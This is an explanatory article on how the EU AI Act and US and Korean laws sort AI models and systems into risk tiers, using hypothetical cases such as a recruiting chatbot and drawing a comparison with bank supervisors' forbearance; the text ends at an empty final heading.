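# Misclassification risk in proportional AI regulation and lessons from banking forbearance

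## What is misclassification in risk-tiered AI regulation?

In proportional (or risk-tiered) regulation, legislators sort products or firms into tiers by the risk they pose and put heavier duties on the higher tiers. Regulators of medical devices and banks have long worked this way. The leading example for artificial intelligence is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Misclassification occurs when a product's tier does not match the risk it now poses. AI products are prone to it because they change after launch and because the most widely used models have no fixed use by which to sort them.

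### Why legislators use tiers

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defends tiers on two grounds. They let regulators concentrate scarce resources on the products that pose the greatest risks, and they keep each firm's burden in line with the harm its product could do. An authority that checked every spam filter as closely as every medical device would soon run out of inspectors, and the makers of spam filters would pay for paperwork that protects nobody. The second ground has legal weight in the EU, because its treaties bar it from going further than its aims require.

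The AI Act is usually described as having four tiers. The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which their makers intend for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or which serve as a safety component of a regulated product. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage the system's risks, check the data behind it, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The third tier, which includes ordinary chatbots, has only transparency duties, mainly that users should know they are talking to a machine. All other systems have no mandatory duties under the Act. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three levels because legal scholars dispute whether the transparency duties form a separate tier.

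According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates have been postponed.

A product's tier determines how much a company must spend on compliance and affects how much anyone knows about the product. Ebers points out that only providers of systems already classified as high-risk must run a risk-management system. A provider in a lower tier therefore has no duty under that rule to look for the risks that would show the tier is wrong, so a product that starts in too low a tier can stay there for a long time.

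### Two errors and three causes

Under-classification means placing a system in a tier too low for the risk it now poses, and over-classification means placing it too high. Ebers gives examples of both. Software that finds duplicate entries in a dataset can fall into the high-risk tier merely because someone uses it in a listed sector, and the provider must then document why it should be exempt. Robots that chat with elderly people in care can fall outside the tier if they do not qualify as medical devices, even though they may affect those people's health.

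Both definitions depend on risk rather than legal correctness, so the care robot may be in the right tier under the Act and still be under-classified. Under-classification leaves the public exposed to harm, while over-classification costs the provider money and takes up inspectors' time on a harmless product.

In a hypothetical case, a small company sells employers a chatbot called Porter, which answers applicants' questions about vacancies, scores applicants on what they write, and sends recruiters a shortlist. Hiring is one of the Act's listed uses, so Porter belongs in the high-risk tier. But the company thinks of Porter as a help desk and classifies it as an ordinary chatbot. The classification is wrong from the day it is made, and a careful reader of the rules would have got it right, since all the facts were available.

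Honest errors of this kind are easy to make. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 practitioners at an industrial company with more than 100,000 employees as they classified AI systems with a web tool. Participants had trouble with terms such as "safety component". Several answered the question about banned practices by imagining how their system might be misused, although the question concerned its intended use. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. The study recorded difficulty and confidence, but not how often participants answered wrongly. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) gives a rough indication of how many cases are doubtful. In its sample, 18 per cent of systems were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear. That count used drafts of the Act from before the final negotiations.

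Porter's makers also have a motive to place it in too low a tier. Because duties grow with the tier, Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers may pick whichever method of measuring risk gives the lowest result, a practice they call "risk hacking". The Act leaves room for this because it defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but does not set a method for measuring either. Suppose Porter marks down an applicant because of a disability in one conversation out of a million. Over ten million conversations a year, the company should expect about ten such cases, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9 per cent. The company could truthfully report either that yearly probability or the negligible-looking probability per conversation. It could also keep few records, observe no cases and put the probability at zero.

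Legislators can also misclassify systems from the start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrows the definition of a safety component because the old wording risked placing systems in the high-risk tier when their risks did not justify it. The new definition excludes functions that serve only convenience or performance.

Suppose instead that Porter at first answers questions about vacancies but does not score applicants, and the company correctly classifies it as an ordinary chatbot. A year later, recruiters begin to read the transcripts and use them to choose interviewees, or the company switches to a stronger model that gives unprompted opinions about applicants. The original classification is now wrong because the risk has changed. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) uses complex systems theory to argue that a low-risk system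 can become high-risk without any technical change if organisations change how they deploy it.

A tier boundary can also become outdated while Porter and its customers stay the same. Suppose Porter runs on a model that was among the most capable in the world at launch. The model's maker must then meet the duties of the systemic-risk tier, the Act's stricter category for the most capable or most influential general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this tier. Three years later, many cheaper models perform better. The model is still above the threshold, but the threshold no longer marks the frontier, so the model is over-classified.

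Ageing can also produce under-classification. The original Act did not explicitly ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union added a ban in July 2026, citing technological and societal developments since the Act was adopted, including the widespread use of such systems.

Each cause of misclassification needs a different remedy. Clearer questions and outside checks would catch the company that mistook a hiring tool for a help desk. A system whose risk changes after launch needs reassessment and a reclassification trigger, which is an event or measurement that starts or compels a move to another tier. Neither remedy helps when the boundary between tiers is out of date, because even an accurate risk measurement would then put the system in the wrong tier. Legislators must change the boundary, or the Commission must do so where they have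 given it that power.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to place

Porter has one job, but the model inside it may be used for thousands. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example.

Classifying a system by use depends on its "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A model that drafts letters, debugs code and summarises medical notes on request has no single intended purpose. Schnitzer and colleagues excluded general-purpose models from their study, but participants whose systems had many functions still often struggled to classify them with confidence.

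Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a finished system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses across all its materials. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This proposal does not cover the underlying model, which a different company may have made. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to definitions of an AI model, which are sparse and often derive from the definition of a system. This makes it hard to give model makers and system makers separate duties.

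During the negotiations on the Act, European legislators responded by adding a category for general-purpose models themselves. Whether a model falls in the category's systemic-risk tier depends on its capabilities and reach. Ebers considers the duties in that tier inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. On this view, a risk-based law regulates applications and stays neutral about technology. A general-purpose model has no particular application, so precise standards for its risks are hard or impossible to write, and the Act names only broad areas such as public health and security. Systemic risk also does not fit the Act's own definition of risk, which refers to the probability of a certain harm, because systemic risk concerns effects on the EU market or on society as a whole.

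Ebers also objects to the compute threshold. Models below it can be as risky as larger ones, and France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, under the threshold. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

The opposing argument is that some risks arise in the model itself, before anybody builds a product on it. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, gives two examples: models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that people fail to control. A law that sorted products by intended purpose alone would miss the weapons risk, because no honest company lists weapons development as its product's intended purpose. Every product that runs on the model may inherit that risk, and the model's maker can test for it once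 for all of them.

This is a good answer to the claim that only applications carry risk. Gasiola and colleagues, writing about the Act's use-based tiers, partly answer the difficulty about probability. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to calculate expected risk, which means multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity and adding up the results. A harm with a severity of one million and a probability of one in ten million scores 0.1, while a nuisance with a severity of 1 that happens half the time scores 0.5. A regulator who used expected risk would therefore put the possible catastrophe in the lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead implies ranking harms by severity first and probability second. That order suits harms that have never happened and whose probability nobody can measure.

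The compute threshold is still flawed because it measures neither the severity nor the probability of harm. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. Ebers does not think the flaw is permanent, since the Commission can revise the figure and add other benchmarks.

### The comparison with banking

Bank supervisors have dealt with changing risks for much longer than AI regulators have. A bank supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks are sound enough to repay their depositors. Its staff read banks' accounts and send examiners to inspect the loans. They can order a weak bank to raise money, stop paying dividends or shrink, and in the worst case the authorities close it.

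Their main gauge is capital, the funds a bank has to absorb losses, which are mostly its owners' money. Suppose a bank has assets worth €100 million, mostly loans, and owes its depositors €92 million. The remaining €8 million is capital, and the capital ratio, which is capital divided by assets, is 8 per cent. (Regulators often weight the assets by risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a loan to a property developer.) If €5 million of the loans go bad, the owners absorb the loss. Assets fall to €95 million, capital to €3 million and the ratio to about 3.2 per cent. Another €4 million of losses would leave the bank owing more than it has.

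Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to apply, or to postpone, a measure that a firm's known condition calls for. A supervisor exercises forbearance if examiners have reported that a bank's capital ratio is 3.2 per cent, the rules call for action, and the supervisor lets the bank carry on. If the bank instead hides its bad loans and keeps reporting 8 per cent, a supervisor who leaves it alone has failed to see a risk rather than exercised forbearance. Forbearance may turn out well, because borrowers sometimes recover.

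Better accounts and more examiners help uncover hidden losses, but they do little when a supervisor already knows about the losses and fails to act. To address this, US legislators introduced prompt corrective action in 1991, a rule that requires certain measures as a bank's capital ratios fall.

The same distinction applies to Porter. An authority that does not know recruiters are choosing interviewees from the transcripts has failed to see a risk. If it receives a report about the practice, accepts the findings and has the power to act, but still leaves Porter classified as an ordinary chatbot for another year, it is forbearing. Some cases lie in between, since an authority that suspects a problem but delays the inspection can truthfully say that it does not know. AI regulators also lack a single agreed measure like the capital ratio, so a provider and an authority can argue for months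 over whether the risk is known.

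## How do AI laws classify general-purpose models, and what can change the classification?

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to the capital ratio is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It usually determines whether a model counts as general-purpose and whether it enters the systemic-risk tier. A capital ratio rises and falls with a bank's financial condition, but training compute can only increase, so it can move a model into the stricter tier but not out of it. Unless legislators change the Act, only a European Commission decision can remove a model from the tier.

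### The two thresholds

Companies cannot easily measure whether a model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicator. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from a text prompt.

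A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model as six times its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 on the same amount of text.

The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the category even at 10^24 operations, and a model below 10^23 belongs inside it if it is broadly capable. The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

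Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model for free under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties and need no representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. They lose these exemptions if the model enters the systemic-risk tier.

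A model enters that tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, still includes the original presumption that a model has such capabilities above 10^25 operations. Although that number is fixed, the capabilities required by the definition change as the most advanced models improve. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that "high-impact" does not mean a fixed level of ability.

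Providers in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties begin when the model meets the test, even if there has been no official decision. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they can apply to models the public never sees. Under the guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally counts as being on the EU market if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

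### Notifying the Commission and contesting the tier

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the full procedure. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week period starts then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

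Suppose that the model inside Porter, the hypothetical recruitment chatbot, is called Tern. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its maker estimates that training took 9 × 10^24 operations and does not notify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. The estimate would therefore be acceptable even if training had taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

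The maker also has to decide which compute to count. The total for the 10^25 test includes compute used to generate artificial training data, even data the maker later threw away. It excludes failed experiments, safety testing and auxiliary models, such as those that score Tern's answers during training. Tern is so close to the threshold that how its maker labels a single large run could decide its tier.

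Efficient models expose a more serious weakness. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. But the Act leaves the Commission to set benchmarks for those capabilities in later legislation, and until it does, the guidelines recognise only compute-based triggers for notification. A model that matched the frontier with 6 × 10^24 operations would meet the legal test, yet on the Commission's reading its provider would have no duty to report it. How well compute tracks risk is a separate problem that grows as training methods improve.

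A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue, together with its notification, that the model is an exception. The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. For example, a company might have used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train an inefficient design that got middling benchmark scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which becomes harder the further the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider that notifies before training has finished must rely partly on forecasts.

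The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have made a capable model safe. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, and safeguards are part of what the systemic-risk tier requires of the provider. This is a sensible classification rule, because if safeguards could take a model out of the tier, its provider would no longer have a duty under the Act to maintain them.

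A provider that contests its model's tier must still meet the duties in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties count from the moment the model met the test. If it accepts them, the duties end only on the day the provider receives the decision. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. For example, if the maker of the inefficient model wins its case and then finds a way to double the model's scores, it must go back to the Commission, which can reverse the decision.

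### Designation and expert alerts

The Commission can also designate a model, placing it in the systemic-risk tier whatever its training compute. To do so, it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A later criterion covers what the model can do, and the European Commission notes in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The remaining criteria concern reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end users is also a criterion.

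Designation is thus the only route into the tier that can respond to a change in the model's surroundings. If Tern stayed at 9 × 10^24 operations but spread from a few hundred companies to 20,000, its reach would satisfy the presumption. Designation would still not be automatic, because the Commission has to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a frontier model. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, and Annex XIII gives them no weights.

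In such a case the new duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. In this second case the duties apply from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission can fine the provider. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose it since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks after that date, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

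A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, recruited by the European Commission, can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons and name a contact at the provider. It also needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 of the 60, under the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

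After an alert, and once it has informed the board of member-state representatives, the Commission "may" demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. Since 10 August 2026 it has had detailed rules for these evaluations, covering how providers give access and how the Commission appoints outside experts (the text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). It could therefore measure a model's capabilities itself instead of relying on the provider's figures.

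Articles 51, 52 and 90 set no deadline for any of the Commission's decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a company to have its affairs handled within a reasonable time, but that is a loose limit. If the Commission takes a year to answer a provider that contests its tier, the provider must meet that tier's duties in the meantime, perhaps needlessly. A slow response to an alert instead leaves the public exposed to the risk. If the Commission accepted the panel's findings and then waited, it would be forbearing in the banking sense without missing any deadline in the Act.

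A neighbouring part of the Act sets a deadline for the AI Office. Under the 2026 amendments, a national authority can ask the Office to look into certain AI systems that only the Office supervises, such as those built by the maker of the underlying model. The Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain openly why it won't. The amendments did not add a deadline to the rule on the panel's alerts.

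### Leaving the tier and moving the line

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment, but not in the first six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

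Article 52 offers this procedure only to models designated under Annex XIII, not to those that entered the tier by crossing 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model may contest the tier when it notifies the Commission, which then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. Neither the Article nor the guidelines set out a way to reopen the question three years later, when dozens of better models may exist. The provider can write to the Commission, but the Act does not require the Commission to consider the letter. These models are the most likely to become over-classified as they age, which is the most predictable error in a tier defined by the frontier, yet their providers have no clear remedy.

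The Commission can change the threshold for everyone through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks, which would close the gap for efficient models, and revise the criteria in Annex XIII.

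After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. A new threshold would therefore normally take effect three to six months after adoption, or sooner if both institutions confirm that they will not object. Drafting and consultation before adoption take additional time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution can revoke the power at any time.

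If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would escape the presumption but would still belong in the tier if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. The change would mainly shift the burden of proof. The provider of a model above the threshold must show that it is an exception, but to classify a model below it, the Commission would need evidence of the model's capabilities or impact.

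### Changes to a model after release

Companies keep training their models after release, and other companies adapt those models. The guidelines treat a change differently depending on who makes it.

If the original provider changes a model, it remains the same model. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from data, and includes everything the provider later builds on that run. For example, if Tern's maker uses a further 2 × 10^24 operations to train it to write software and sells the result as Tern 2, the Commission still counts one model, now with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass 10^25, and the duties of the systemic-risk tier apply once the total passes that threshold. If the maker had started again with a new pre-training run, the result would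 have been a new model with its own total.

Because the model stays the same in law, several duties continue throughout its life:

- The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date, for every model.
- The copyright policy continues to apply to later training. The public summary needs an update only in the circumstances that the AI Office specifies.
- In the systemic-risk tier, the provider must assess and reduce risks continuously, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions about the model.
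- Cybersecurity protection in that tier also covers the whole lifecycle, where appropriate.

This partly addresses the concern that risks can change after classification. A provider already in the systemic-risk tier cannot rely on the tests it ran at launch. A provider in the ordinary tier must keep its paperwork current and track its compute, but these rules do not require it to look for new systemic risks.

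A downstream modifier, a company that alters another company's model, usually does not become the provider of the altered model. It does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. Tern's original training took 9 × 10^24 operations, so its threshold is 3 × 10^24. If Porter's makers train Tern further on a billion tokens of job interviews, they use about 6 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. They still have any duties that apply to Porter itself, including those for high-risk uses.

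The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a single absolute threshold, a company adapting a large model would become a provider after training it on far less new data than a company adapting a small model. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach a third of the original compute and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

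The rule can conflict with the 10^25 threshold. Suppose an unrelated software company, rather than Tern's maker, had spent the 2 × 10^24 operations on coding skills. The finished model would be identical, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 operations. But the company would not normally become a provider, because it used less than a third of Tern's original compute, and the version that Tern's maker sells would still be at 9 × 10^24. Read literally, the guidelines would not require either company to notify the Commission. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and it can still designate the model, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

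The threshold also depends on whether the modifier knows how much compute went into the original model. If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for an original in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 for any other. For example, a medical company might train the original Tern on a trillion tokens of clinical text, using 6 × 10^23 operations. If Tern's maker has published its compute, the company is at a fifth of the threshold and does not become a provider. If the maker has kept the figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10^22 and the company becomes a provider for the same work.

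A modifier that becomes a provider takes on duties that depend on the original model's tier. If the original is an ordinary model, the modifier has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original is in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the altered version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the tier's duties, on the reasoning that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of so large a change.

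It can also be unclear who made the change. Many companies fine-tune a model through its maker's online service and never hold the weights, the model's learned parameters. The Commission decides these cases individually and treats control over the weights as an important factor.

### Thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

California also classifies models by compute, but its threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total. At 1.1 × 10^25 operations, Tern would be in the EU's systemic-risk tier but well below California's threshold.

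SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can therefore gain or lose these duties as its sales change, even if its models stay the same. The law has no counterpart to designation, so state officials cannot extend it to a smaller model that proves dangerous. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the state legislature.

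New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to the Californian law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It differs in giving supervision to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The government can change the threshold by amending the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, whereas the Commission must allow time for objections and California would need a new statute.

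## What happens when a general-purpose system is put to a high-risk use?

The AI Act also classifies AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. This classification depends on what a system is for, regardless of training compute. Tern, the hypothetical model just below the 10^25 threshold, could stay in the ordinary tier for models while a hiring product built on it belonged in the high-risk tier for systems.

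Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) uses invented cases to test the Act's rules for changes to a system or its use. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes into the high-risk tier. The product-safety route covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside body to check it. The other covers any system whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses through delegated acts. Its first review, in May 2026, found no immediate need for changes, according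 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm. activeMind.legal, a law firm, reproduces the four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard layout.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement.
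- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the provider must document its reasoning before launch, register the system and show the documentation to an authority that asks for it. If the authority disagrees, it can use a separate procedure to correct the classification.

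A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Porter, the hypothetical recruitment chatbot, appears to do this when it scores applicants, so its makers could not claim the exemption even if they called the scores preparatory.

They also could not avoid high-risk classification by having a recruiter make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it changes neither a system's purpose nor the area in which it is used. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Similarly, the Commission does not allow model providers to leave the systemic-risk tier by pointing to their safeguards.

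### Which changes count

If a system already in the high-risk tier undergoes a "substantial modification", the law treats it as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. CERRE notes that, under this definition, a modification could also take a system out of the high-risk tier.

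In one of its cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The human resources (HR) department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE finds four smaller changes harder to judge:

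- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift the results for some demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

What happens depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. If a provider describes its system and future updates broadly at the start, it can later make changes that would require a repeat assessment under a narrower description. But a system that keeps learning after launch must stay within the changes its provider assessed and documented in advance.

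Under Article 25(1)(c), a company becomes the provider of a system outside the high-risk tier if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The company need not train anything, so the one-third rule for modified models is irrelevant here.

A significant design change is a further trigger for high-risk systems that were on the market before the Act's cut-off date. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, providers can keep selling these systems without the high-risk duties as long as the design stays the same. A significant change brings in all the duties at once, which gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

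### A recruiting tool built on a chatbot

In the clearest of CERRE's cases, a company licenses a chatbot and connects its own software to it through an API. The software sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, but hiring is listed as a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the chatbot has not changed. The model inside the chatbot stays in the same tier.

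The company that built the tool must notice the change. CERRE finds no direct duty for the company to tell the chatbot's maker, and a maker with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all build. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, where an authority could find the tool, but a company that has not realised it is a provider will not register it.

Under the amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's maker must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The recruiting company would then have to show that its tool complies without that help.

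Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. That paragraph has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. CERRE asked whether such a supplier must still help. The amendments, which entered into force in July 2026, did not answer the question.

### Staff who use a general assistant to compare candidates

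Suppose instead that an employer licenses the chatbot as an assistant for all its staff. The HR department still screens and ranks applicants by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs. Some HR staff also ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether the employer has become the provider of a high-risk system. It has the same doubt about a university whose lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions.

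A system's intended purpose depends on its provider's materials, which do not change when an employee types a new request. If managers wrote a guide that recommended using the assistant to compare candidates, the employer would look more like a company that had given the system a new purpose. The Act does not specify how much use is enough to change the purpose. The employer is best placed to notice the new use, but its managers may not know what staff ask the assistant to do.

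If the employer did become a provider, it might claim that summaries qualify for the exemption as preparatory work. Comparisons of named candidates look much more like profiling, which rules out the exemption.

The European Commission's draft guidelines suggest that the answer may depend on whether the assistant's maker consistently excluded high-risk uses. If it did not, the general-purpose system would itself count as high-risk, and the maker would have been its provider from the start. The draft applies this particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and comparing CVs is an easily foreseeable use of an office assistant. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply in that case, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

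A maker whose materials all clearly rule out use in hiring has a much better case for staying outside the high-risk tier, and it does not have to help a new provider. An employer whose staff use the system for hiring anyway risks becoming that provider.

Supervision may also be split. The AI Office is usually the sole supervisor of an assistant when the same company built the underlying model, but a national authority still supervises an unrelated employer that uses the assistant. The AI Office can then question the company about its marketing, while the national authority can question the employer about its HR department.

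### Assistants that act on their own

In CERRE's next case, the maker gives the assistant the ability to plan and use external tools. Suppose a manager connects it to the company's email and personnel files and asks it to fill a vacancy. It might read the applications, reject the weakest and invite the other applicants to interviews. A product sold for screening applicants would be high-risk, but here neither the maker nor the employer chose that purpose.

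Article 25(1)(c) fits this case badly because it is written for cases where someone decides to put a system to a new use. CERRE says the Commission may need to explain how the rule applies and who is responsible, but it does not say that the assistant stays outside the high-risk tier. The maker knows it has added the new abilities but may not see how each customer's assistant uses them. The employer could check the assistant's activity, but it has made no decision about recruitment software that would prompt it to do so.

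### A hospital where one update affects other systems

In the hospital case, four high-risk systems from different vendors pass information along a chain. Each has had its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
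- System C monitors patients on the ward. It alerts staff to smaller changes in high-risk patients and tolerates larger ones in low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms.
- System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B's and C's vendors validated their systems on A's old scores. Suppose A used to rate a fit 80-year-old as high-risk and now rates her as low-risk. C will now alert a nurse only after larger changes in her vital signs, but its vendor may never have tested that setting on patients like her. C may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and D may use its output to plan her discharge.

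The law does not reclassify any of the four systems, because all are already in the high-risk tier and none, judged alone, has undergone a substantial modification. Vendors must monitor their high-risk systems after sale, so C's vendor might detect the decline without knowing that A's update caused it. A's vendor knows about the update but may not know how C uses the scores. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, yet CERRE finds it unclear how the vendors and the hospital should share responsibility.

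Porter could have the same problem. If Tern's maker released a version that scored applicants higher on average, the shortlist cut-offs Porter's customers had set for the old version would let more people through.

### The missing baseline

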